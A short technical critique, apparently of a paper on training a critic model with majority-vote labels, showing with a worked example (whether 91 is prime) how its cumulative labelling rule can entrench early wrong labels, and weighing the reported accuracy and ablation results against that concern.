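The labelling rule can preserve an early mistake. Suppose one answer claims that 91 is prime and the other gives 7 times 13. A verdict of +1 favours the correct answer, and −1 favours the wrong one. In the first round, five of eight critiques prefer the wrong answer, so the label is −1. In the next round, seven of eight prefer the correct answer, and their mean verdict is +0.75. Adding the earlier label gives −0.25, so the label stays −1 and training penalises the seven correct critiques. Even eight correct verdicts would only bring the total to zero. According to the paper, early mistakes should lose influence as labels accumulate, but under this rule each wrong label also makes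 the next one more likely to be wrong.

The measured labels were better than this example might suggest, with accuracy rising from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. If each batch holds 64 pairs, one pass through the data takes about 200 steps, which means that much of the rise came from pairs the critic was judging for the first time rather than from corrections of old labels.

In another test, the researchers removed the pairs with wrong labels and trained again, and the average benchmark score barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. The wrong labels therefore had little apparent effect on the scores, but training on them may still have made the critic more consistently wrong on those pairs. Comparing the number of pairs with all eight verdicts wrong before and after training would show whether it did.

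The danger is greatest when only a minority of critiques find the fault. DeepSeekMath-V2 can base a proof's label on two of eight critiques if further checks confirm them, whereas ConsistRM would penalise both for disagreeing with the majority.
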